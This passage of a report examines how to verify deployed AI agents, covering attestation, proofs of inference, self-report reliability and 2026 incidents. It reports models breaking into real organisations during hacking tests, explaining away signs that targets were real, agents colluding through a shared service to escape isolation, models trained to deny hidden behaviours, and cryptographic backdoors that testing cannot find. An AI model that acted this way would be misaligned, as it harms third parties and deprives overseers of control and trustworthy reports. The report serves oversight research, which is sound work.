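*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that process images. One small Qwen model reported 61% of injections but named only 3.3% of the concepts. By contrast, Gemma-3-27B named the concept more often when researchers asked about its thoughts than when the injection alone pushed it towards the word.

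Even the detection may not depend on special access to inner states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials without an injection, in which they instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Models that had passed Lindsey's test often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama-3.1-70B did little better than chance. A simple mechanism that responds to anything abnormal would produce the same results.

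Singh and colleagues claim only that this test can't establish introspection, not that models are incapable of it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) finds components inside a model that control whether the model reports an intervention and where it locates the intervention. The study argues that the reports are more than a direct translation of the disturbance into words, but allows that the process may begin with an alarm of this kind.

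Other kinds of test also give conflicting results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites one experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

All of these experiments test something much simpler than what the supervisor wants to know. "Dust" is a single concept that a researcher had just injected. An aim such as keeping customers happy by promising too much might affect thousands of replies without ever appearing as a distinct "thought", and nobody knows how to inject such an aim and check the agent's answer.

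### Admissions and denials

An agent's admission may be informative even if its denial isn't. Lindsey's results fit this. If a researcher injects a concept into Opus 4.1 in half the trials, a "yes" from the model makes an injection almost certain, but a "no" lowers the chance only from 50% to 44%, because the model misses most injections.

That certainty depends on how common injections are. Zero false reports in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-report rate of up to about 3%. If that rate were 3% and only 1% of trials involved an injection, a "yes" would mean a 6% chance that an injection had occurred. Supervisors mostly look for rare faults, so the rate of false admissions matters a great deal to them.

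Some models often confess falsely. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how often models confessed to traits they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B did so on 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions, and two Qwen models did so on 0 to 2.5%. Suppose one model in a hundred has such a trait and always confesses to it. If models without the trait falsely confess 20% of the time, about 5% of confessions would be true. If they do so 2.5% of the time, about 29% would be true.

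A detailed confession can be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a confession from a control model with no planted hidden behaviour. The model described specific, sinister-sounding goals of maximising engagement and collecting data, and the details depended largely on the question.

Models can also be trained to deny their behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) gave copies of Llama 3.3 one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained them not to confess. The copies confessed less often after this second round of training. If a developer trained a model this way before the email company approved it, the check for R1 would not reveal the training.

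Developers have also tried to train models to be honest about their own behaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises work that OpenAI published in 2025, in which a model writes its main answer and then a separate confession. OpenAI scored the confession's honesty separately from the task, so that admitting a shortcut would not reduce the model's reward for the answer. The trained models seldom failed to report misbehaviour. Other researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models also became more likely to admit hidden aims. Anthropic compared several ways to get honest answers from models and found that prompts encouraging honesty and fine-tuning on general examples of honesty worked best.

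*Split Personality Training* puts the honest behaviour in an adapter that the operator switches on only for an audit. The main model's weights stay the same, so the training can't make its ordinary work worse. An email company using this method would need evidence that the adapter was on when the model answered the auditor.

All such results come from tests, and a model that recognises a test may be more honest in it than in real use. Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and always confesses in those, but confesses to only 20% of its misbehaviour otherwise. Testers would measure a confession rate of 60%, but the rate in real use would be 20%. Smyth and colleagues call this problem a major threat to safety benchmarks. They used neutral prompts and the agents' normal software to make recognition less likely, but did not measure how often it happened.

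The paper also points out that if models mislead more when they think nobody is watching, the true rate is even higher than the one it found. By the same reasoning, a test that finds a model confesses reliably would overstate how reliably it confesses.

An agent's admission is therefore best used as a reason to investigate. If instance 614 reports that it promised a customer a refund she was not entitled to, someone can check the sent email within a minute. If it reports that it secretly wants to maximise engagement, the company can examine its past replies for signs of this, but should not treat the statement as a finding. In either case, the company should not cancel an inspection because the agent denies a problem.

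### When an agent signs its own report

If a company has each instance sign its self-report, the signature shows which instance made the report but not whether the report is true. If all 1,000 instances copy "The filter is on" from their prompts and sign it, the 1% that lack the filter will have signed a false statement.

Hardware such as a TEE could show that the approved model wrote the sentence under the approved prompt, but the model would still have no information about the filter. The supervisor should want a measurement of the filter itself, signed by something the model doesn't control.

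The two are easy to confuse when an agent presents the evidence. Jin and colleagues gave their guarded chat agent an attestation "skill", a tool it can decide to use, so that it could offer proof when someone asked a high-stakes question. The agent first sends its intended reply to a small server inside the enclave, which obtains a signed document covering that text. The agent then writes its visible reply, usually with a summary of the proof, and the user can type a command to get the full document.

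In the sample conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency, and asks for an attested answer. The agent advises against it and wrongly adds that "the exact response above" is embedded in the signed document. The model had written its advice twice in slightly different words. The visible reply begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", while the signed text begins "No. Do not put the whole".

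The difference is harmless here because both versions give the same advice. But a user who relied on the agent's summary would believe the signature covered words it did not cover. The summary also includes the line "tee_verified: true", which is ordinary model text that a chatbot with no guardrail and no TEE could also write.

The full document is different because the server attaches it and the model writes none of it. A careful user would ignore the summary, request the document, check its signature and compare the signed text with the reply on the screen. Few people will do this by hand, so the chat program should do it and show a warning if the texts differ.

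The email company can avoid the problem by having its harness, rather than the model, request a signature for the exact text of every email just before sending it. An agent that chooses when to offer proof could omit it from the replies that most need checking, and a customer who received no proof would not know whether that was a choice, a fault or normal practice.

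## From an approved configuration to expected behaviour

Suppose the email company has tested a configuration of its agent, recorded the hashes, and received fresh evidence that instance 614 matches them. To conclude that instance 614 will treat customers as the agent did in the tests, the supervisor needs more than Ristea and Mavroudis's two premises, that the configuration passed its evaluation and that the instance runs it. The configuration must also behave the same way on different servers and days, and the tests must resemble the emails that customers will send.

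| Step in the argument | What supports it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The configuration passed the tests | A signed record of the test run | Someone tested a different version, or the tests measured the wrong thing |
| Instance 614 has that configuration | Attestation | Nobody measured something that affects behaviour |
| The same configuration behaves the same way | Repeated tests on live servers | Faults in servers, compilers or chips |
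| The tests resemble live work | Samples of real emails | New kinds of email, hidden triggers, or customers who look for weaknesses |

### Binding a test score to a model

A published test score is usually only as trustworthy as whoever ran the test. A developer could test one model and sell another, or train a model on the test questions. The auditor may therefore want to keep the questions secret from the developer, who wants to keep the model's weights secret.

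Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a TEE to satisfy both:

1. The TEE starts from a public software image and creates a key pair. It signs a statement that ties the public key to that image.
2. The developer checks the statement and sends the model, encrypted so that only the TEE can read it. The auditor sends the test program and the questions in the same way.
3. The TEE decrypts everything, runs the test in a sandbox and produces a score.
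4. It signs the hashes of the model and the test together with the score, and publishes the result in a public log.
5. Another TEE later serves the model to users. It loads the model only if the hash matches the log, and signs a statement with each reply that links the prompt, the reply, the model and the score.

The paper's pseudocode leaves the score out of the signed data, although the text describes a signature that covers it. Anyone who builds the system should sign the score too, or the log could contain a score that the TEE never computed.

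The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in an Amazon Nitro Enclave without a GPU. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which cover multiple-choice knowledge questions, summaries and toxic chat.

| | Enclave | Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Correct answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
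| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for an ordinary CPU. The prices in the table imply that the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from working without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with a protected GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference.

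The researchers also had to compress the model to fit in the enclave's limited memory. Their design lets a developer test the compressed version and deploy the full one, with signed evidence that the compressed version came from the full one. They treat the compressed version's score as a valid approximation of the full model's, but in their results the full model's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points higher. Part of that gap may come from chance or from other differences between the set-ups, but an email company should still insist on a test of the exact file it deploys.

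In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a version that uses an Intel TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, so it could test the same Llama model without compressing it. Their system signs evidence about many operations besides evaluation, including training, fine-tuning and chat sessions. A verifier can link these signed records. For example, one might show that a model came from a certain fine-tuning run, another that it got a certain score, and a third that it wrote a certain reply.

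Large datasets cause a problem here because they don't fit in protected memory, and whoever controls the machine could alter them on disk during a run. The researchers' solution is to hash each record *dᵢ*, together with its position *i*, as the program reads it. They then multiply the results in a finite number system:

*H* = ∏ *h*(*dᵢ*, *i*).

Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so a training program can read the records in random order and still produce the expected value. Replacing a record or putting one in the wrong position changes that value.

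Evaluating the Llama model on the knowledge benchmark took 8.8 minutes with this method, instead of 7.8 without the measurements. A chat session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds instead of 227, an increase of 13%. The paper's advertised overhead of less than 11% is a share of the total time, and even by that calculation the Llama chat session comes to 11.4%. A proof for a single exchange took 43 seconds instead of 15, mostly because the system had to hash the model first. None of these figures include the time added by the protected virtual machine itself. The design does not defend against side channels or physical attacks.

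Both systems sign the result of a fixed test, but some questions need judgement, such as whether last week's emails misled anybody. A 2026 proposal called an auditor in a box puts an open-weight language model inside a TEE to answer such questions about private data. The email company and a regulator would first agree on and sign a plan that fixes the model, its prompt, the data it reads and what it may report, perhaps only "yes" or "no". The TEE would run only that plan, and the regulator would get an answer without reading anyone's email.

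The evidence would prove that the agreed model gave that answer about the data it received. The model could be wrong, so the proposal includes an appeals process in which the company can supply more context. The company could also test text on its own copy of the auditor until it found some that made the auditor answer "no". Someone also has to check that the company submitted all of last week's emails. The mail server's records would help if the regulator trusts the server.

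### Identical weights, different replies

Anthropic's three serving faults of August and September 2025 show how a model's replies can get worse without retraining. The routing fault sent up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic reports that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic does not say whether those servers held the same weights as the correct ones, so the other two faults are clearer examples.

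On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

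The third fault was in a compiler, which translates the serving software into instructions for the chip. At each step a model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one token. To save time, Anthropic's TPU servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model settings, the compiled version of this method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

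Suppose instance 614 is about to tell a customer when her parcel will arrive, and the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 90%, "Monday" 6% and "Friday" 4%. If the software drops "Tuesday", the instance will write "Monday" 60% of the time and "Friday" 40% of the time. The customer gets the wrong day even though the model gave the right one the highest probability.

The compiler fault was hard to find because it was intermittent, depending on which operations ran before and after and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden it until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

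Hashes of the weights would have matched throughout. A hash of the serving software would have changed when Anthropic deployed the new code, but Anthropic had checked that code and would presumably have approved the new hash. The company's evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

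The email company could do something similar by sending every instance 20 test emails a day. If a fault spoiled 1% of replies across the fleet, about 200 of the 20,000 test replies would be bad, and someone would notice. If the same fault affected only eight instances, the company should expect one or two bad test replies, which would look like noise unless the company kept a separate record for each server.

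Replies can also differ when nothing is wrong. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order of the additions can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which engineers sent the same prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though they had set it always to choose the most probable token. Special software can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware, but not across a fleet with several kinds of chip. Test results therefore support a claim about how often a configuration fails, rather than about what it will write in a particular case.

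### Checking which model produced a reply

A supervisor who can't get hardware evidence, or doesn't trust it, can look for signs of the approved model in the replies themselves. Statistical tests need the least cooperation from the provider. Karvonen and colleagues describe one that collects replies from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then compares them using a measure *k* of how similar two texts are:

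*D* = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)].

Here E is an average, *x* and *x′* are replies from the service, and *y* and *y′* are replies from the trusted copy. If replies from different sources are as similar as replies from the same source, *D* is close to zero. Another test takes one reply from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, and scores each by how highly the model ranks its tokens. If the service runs the same model, its reply's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other 100 scores.

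Such tests can show only that replies resemble those of the approved model, and a dishonest provider can imitate the feature a test measures. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with a simple detector that measures the average probability the reference model assigns to a reply. When they adjusted a compressed model's temperature until that average matched the original's, the detector did little better than chance.

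The Token-DiFR method recomputes each choice of token. A model gives every possible token *i* a score *ℓᵢ*. The serving software adds random noise *gᵢ*, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total, *zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T gᵢ*. The noise comes from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. A verifier with the seed, the prompt and the weights can therefore work out which token the approved model should have picked. If it gets token *u* where the provider reported token *t*, it records the gap *δ* = *zᵤ* − *zₜ*. Occasional small gaps are consistent with rounding, but frequent or large ones suggest a different model or setting.

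When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched the verifier's exactly. The verifier can process a finished reply all at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. Token-DiFR distinguished a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, roughly the length of two short emails. Detecting subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

The researchers also simulated a fault similar to Anthropic's, in which the software ignored the model's probabilities in 1% of steps and chose at random among the top few tokens. For one Qwen model served on different kinds of GPU, the standard score missed both the mildest version of this fault and a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps worked much better. The email company could use the method on an open-weight model that it runs itself, but not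 on a closed one.

With a cryptographic proof of inference, a verifier can check which weights produced a reply without having the weights or trusting a chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them much as a hash does. It then sends a reply with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it from the given prompt. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else, including the weights themselves.

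These proofs are still expensive, but their cost has fallen quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters. On one GPU, a proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. If the email fleet handled 100,000 emails a day and each used 4,096 tokens, proving every reply would require about 107 GPUs running around the clock, cost $6,400 a day and produce about 13 terabytes of proofs a day. The company could instead prove a random 1% of replies for $64 a day.

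Sable is not zero-knowledge, so it suits open-weight models. It also needs exact arithmetic, which ordinary models don't use, so Solberg converted the model to use only whole numbers. The converted model's most likely next token differs from the original's at about 14% of positions. On two standard benchmarks, whole-number versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. The company would have to test and run the whole-number version, because the proof covers only that version.

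Other systems have different limits. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and can handle Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. But by default each proof covers only one token, and FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a server normally takes to read the same text.

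Song's alternative keeps the model's ordinary arithmetic and proves randomly chosen parts of the computation. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that threshold to 10% would require about 6.6 times as many samples. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also checks only a sample, so a single check may miss cheating. Its server took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the record of a Llama-2-7B computation, while an earlier system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. Proving time also depends on software and hardware. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, took 104 seconds on ordinary processors for just 16 tokens of context.

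| Method | What it can establish | What the verifier needs | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | The replies resemble the approved model's | Many replies and a trusted copy of the model | Mostly the extra replies |
| Token-DiFR | The tokens are almost all those the approved model would pick | The weights, prompt and seed | One fast pass over each reply it checks |
| Sable | The whole-number model produced exactly this reply | The proof and the commitment | 41 to 50 times the original computation |
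| TEE evidence | The measured model produced this reply, if the hardware is sound | The evidence and reference values | About 13% for the 50-prompt Llama session |

The approved model, running correctly, could promise a customer a refund that she isn't entitled to. The statistical test would still pass, Token-DiFR would find the expected tokens, and the proof and the hardware evidence would be valid. All four methods check where the text came from, and the promise came from the approved model. They would also accept the model's reply to a hostile email, because the email is part of the input. Song explicitly excludes whether outside tools return true information and whether the model itself cuts its reasoning short.

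### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the company runs 3,000 test emails through the approved configuration and finds no failures. The calculation that limited AEGIS's false-alarm rate also gives the highest failure rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with this result:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%.

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. At 100,000 emails a day, the fleet could still fail about 100 times daily.

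| Failures the company will tolerate | Failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a day | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10 a day | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1 a day | 0.001% | 300,000 |
| 1 a year | about 0.000003% | about 110 million |

If each test uses 1,000 tokens, 300,000 tests would take about 17 days on the GPU that Schnabl and colleagues used and cost $360. In their enclave, the same tests would take five years and cost $17,400. Several machines could share the work, but most companies could not run the tests in the last row of the table.

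The calculation also assumes that the company recognises every failure. If the program that grades the replies misses half of the misleading ones, the limit doubles to 0.2%, or 200 failures a day. The tests must also be independent. Three thousand rewordings of ten situations may provide little more evidence than ten tests, and ten tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26%. If the company finds a failure, changes the prompt and reruns the same emails until every reply passes, it has partly fitted the prompt to those emails and needs new ones to measure the failure rate.

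Results from even 3,000 good tests apply only to the kinds of email tested. Suppose 1% of live emails are of a kind the tests left out, for example because a courier has just gone on strike, and the instances mishandle a fifth of those. That adds 200 failures a day, whatever the test results were. The failures would also happen together, because all 1,000 instances have the same weakness and would start receiving emails about the strike on the same day. A customer who discovers an email that gets an undeserved refund can cause more failures by sending it repeatedly or sharing it online. The model may also recognise a test and behave better in it.

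The company can reduce the mismatch by reviewing live replies. If people check 300 randomly chosen replies a day for ten days and find no failures, the same 0.1% limit applies to replies to real customers. But the limit only covers those ten days, and the next strike or product launch could suddenly change the failure rate.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

More tests help to find accidental failures, but they may be useless against failures hidden on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest developer can hide such a failure from anybody who only tests the model.

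The construction uses a digital signature. The developer keeps a private key and builds a classifier that works normally unless its input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the developer wants. The developer can turn an ordinary input into a trigger by making small changes that encode a signature.

The filter in R5 might be such a classifier. A dishonest supplier could get any email past it by changing a few spaces and punctuation marks in a pattern that only the supplier can produce. Finding a trigger without the key is as hard as forging a signature. If each random guess had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success, a tester who made a billion guesses a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding one. The filter's hash would still match, as it would with any fault present at approval.

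The result assumes that the developer is dishonest, that the signature scheme is secure against anyone with realistic computing power, and that the testers cannot look inside the classifier, where they might notice the part that checks signatures. A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. Its proof relies on another cryptographic assumption and covers only simple kinds of network, such as one with a random layer that training leaves unchanged, not today's large language models. The two results rule out a general guarantee that enough testing will find a backdoor, but neither is evidence that backdoors are common.

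Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can provide evidence about training by signing hashes of the training data, the settings and the finished model. This makes it harder for a supplier to add a signature check unnoticed. In the second construction, however, the developer uses the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers, so the evidence would also have to cover the source of those numbers. So far the researchers have tested their training evidence on GPT-2, which is thousands of times smaller than the largest current models.

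The company can also limit what a backdoor could achieve. If ordinary code in the harness caps refunds at £80, a hidden trigger in the model can't raise the cap.

### What formal proofs and interpretability could add

A mathematical proof about a model could cover every input of a certain kind, including inputs nobody tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) produced such proofs for very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks to pick the largest of a few numbers, then used an understanding of how the networks did this to prove a minimum accuracy. Their method needed an exact definition of a correct answer, and "misleading" is harder to define exactly than "largest".

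Formal methods are further along for the systems around the model. Song reports 696 machine-checked definitions and results for FlashProve-Next. Solberg notes that FlashProve's protocol has machine-checked proofs, although its developers tested the programs that implement it rather than proving them correct. These proofs give stronger grounds for believing that the approved model wrote a reply, but they don't show whether the reply will mislead a customer.

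Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its weights and activations. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting known flaws in the systems that score models during training, and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the result doesn't show what interpretability can do alone.

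The email company could reasonably refuse to approve a model if such an audit found a hidden aim. A clean audit is harder to interpret, because the company needs to know how often the method misses hidden aims. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has one. A clean result from an audit that finds three in four hidden aims and never raises a false alarm would reduce that to about 0.25%. The study had only four teams and one planted aim, too few to establish that detection rate. An aim that a model acquires by accident in training may also be harder to find than one that researchers planted.

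## Testing the method on the agent incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that AI models being tested for hacking ability had broken into other organisations' computers. In each case the models had internet access that nobody had meant to give them. Attestation is supposed to catch this sort of mistake, so the incidents are a good test of it.

Attestation tests whether the running configuration is one that the organisation approved. Passing this test guarantees that the configuration keeps the safety invariant only if every approved configuration does. If an engineer opens a firewall by mistake, a verifier that measures the firewall will detect that the running configuration differs from the approved one. But if the approved firewall rules already leave a way out, the evidence matches and the verifier accepts the configuration.

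Everything below about what attestation would have shown is a counterfactual judgement, inferred from published accounts of the incidents.

### Anthropic's test runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, where the task is to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built the environments.

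The prompt told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the data, but the connection was open. Anthropic knew what the prompt stated and Irregular had set up the environment, so either could have compared the prompt with the environment. Neither company knew about the open connection until July, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

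The useful check would have been to measure the settings that block internet access and then try to reach an outside address from inside the environment. The attempt should have failed, and its success would have revealed the problem before the exercise began. Measuring the prompt would not have helped, because it was the prompt Anthropic meant to use and its hash would have matched. A hash of the software on the model's machine might have matched too, since the settings that block internet access may be elsewhere on the network.

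That check also needs a reference value, and the two companies may not have agreed on one. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the access as unintentional, but adds that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each exercise's set-up and assumptions with customers. If Irregular had taken the reference values from its own working environment, "connection open" could have been one of them, and the check would have passed. Anthropic would have had to supply the value "no connection", because its prompt depended on it.

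Signed evidence would have added little here. Irregular had no apparent wish to deceive Anthropic, so emailing the result of an unsigned connection test would probably have worked as well. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time for people to inspect each one, but a program can test a connection in seconds.

Checking the configuration would also have been much easier than looking for bad behaviour. Only six of the 141,006 runs showed such behaviour, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing an example. A connection test can find the fault in any run where the connection is open, even if the model never uses it.

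The first review missed some transcripts from environments that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found these transcripts, which included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of an internet connection and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, but found nothing else as serious. With a signed record of each run's network settings, Anthropic could have directly listed the runs that had an open connection.

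### What a closed connection would have left unknown

Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The incidents are therefore the best case for attestation among those of 2026, provided that a failed check would have stopped the exercise from starting. But a passed check would have given no information about how the models would act if they reached a real system.

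In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised this judgment in September, after finding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. It also regretted relying on what Claude *said* it believed. In a simulated version of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

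One internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued. Even with a perfect measurement of the model and everything it had read, a supervisor could not have predicted whether it would stop.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, which will last eight weeks at first and may change this account again.

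One of the exercises also had a fault that no comparison with approved values would have found. Irregular had invented a company for the model to attack, and the company's name matched a real internet domain. Irregular normally checks for such matches when it chooses a name, but it missed this one. It also points out that people constantly register new domains. A name that was safe when approved may therefore not be safe a year later, even though the file describing the exercise would still have the same hash.

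### Meta's account

Meta's case appears to have the same cause. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026), a Meta spokesperson blames "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that inadvertently gave a Meta model internet access. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) reports that the model exploited a security flaw in another company's service and that Meta was still investigating.

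Outsiders know less about this incident than about Anthropic's. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, calls Meta's statement very brief and vague. Nobody outside the two companies can tell whether Meta's prompt was also false about the network or simply didn't mention the internet.

Irregular maintains that its customers' later disclosures all concern the same underlying issue that Anthropic disclosed first. Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, objects that a shared cause does not make several break-ins a single incident. He is right, but the shared cause is useful for attestation because a failed check by any one customer could have warned the others if Irregular had passed on the result.

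### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July were taking a hacking test in OpenAI's research environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent had its own isolated container with no direct internet access. The agents could reach an internal service that supplied the ordinary software packages they needed for their work.

OpenAI relied on two invariants: the agents could not reach the public internet, and they could not communicate with one another. Both depended on the package service, which was not part of any agent.

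The second was probably never true. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) note in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the service does not appear to have been designed to isolate its users from one another. An agent that had only the permissions it needed to install packages could also leave messages for other agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

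If OpenAI had attested each of those 1,200 agents at startup, they would presumably all have passed, because each would have had the approved model, prompt, tools and permissions. The fault lay in what the approved permissions allowed, and a verifier that checks one agent at a time would not normally check for that. A system such as AEGIS, which compares agents with one another, would have had a better chance of detecting the problem. But agents that install packages from a shared service leave overlapping traces all day, so AEGIS might also have raised many false alarms.

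The first invariant failed because the package service had flaws that OpenAI did not know about. The block on direct access was in place, and a verifier would have confirmed it. A hash of the service's software would also have matched the approved version, which contained the same flaws. OpenAI concludes that blocking direct access was insufficient while agents could reach and exploit shared services.

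### When the configuration did change

On 26 June agents also gained administrator control of the package service, a departure that attestation could have detected. Over the following days they added accounts and code to the service, and OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. An independent program that compared the service's administrator accounts and installed code with an approved list every hour would probably have raised an alarm on the first day.

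Such a check would have had to run outside the service, out of the agents' reach, and keep running after start-up. Protecting the measuring program with hardware would have been more valuable here than in Anthropic's case, where nobody was trying to deceive the verifier.

OpenAI got a warning on the second day, 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Around 26 May, another internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and getting internet access they were not supposed to have.

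Another alert might have met the same response. Attestation would have changed the outcome only if a failed check had automatically withdrawn the agents' access under a rule OpenAI had set in advance. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw it had found and removed the shared login that all the agents had used. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, an agent reached the public internet again. A verifier with updated reference values would have approved the rebuilt service, because the service matched what OpenAI had just decided was safe.

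Hashes are most useful against substitutions like the one in a smaller incident on 9 July, when an agent caused the service to store a substituted software image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the substitute. A machine that fetched images only by name could have run it, but comparing the image's hash with an approved value would have prevented that.

The table sets out each invariant. Its last two columns are counterfactual judgements.

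| Case | What people assumed | What was true | Could a measurement have covered it? | What would still have been missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model had no internet access | The connection was open | Yes, with a check of the network settings and a connection test | An agreed reference value, and evidence of how the model treats real systems |
| Meta | Presumably the same | The connection was open | Probably, with the same check | A public account of what the model had been told |
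| OpenAI: internet access | Agents could not get out | They got out through unknown flaws in an approved service | Only the block on direct access, which would have passed | Evidence that the service had no such flaws |
| OpenAI: separation | Agents could not communicate | Their ordinary permissions let them leave messages | Not by checking each agent separately | A test of what agents could do together |
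| OpenAI: package service, 26 June to 5 July | The service was as OpenAI had set it up | Agents had added accounts and code | Yes, with repeated checks from outside the service | A rule that a failed check stops the test |

OpenAI is the only source on the intended set-up. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises, but their scope did not include the earlier incidents from training or checking the company's own report.

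### Testing the approved configuration itself

In two other cases that summer, someone had apparently chosen to give the model the access it used. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, so evidence of an open connection would have matched their plan. ComplexDiscovery describes a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in which an overly broad list of permitted addresses let the model fetch the benchmark's answers from GitHub. Attestation could have confirmed that the machine was using that list, but it could not have shown that the list was too broad.

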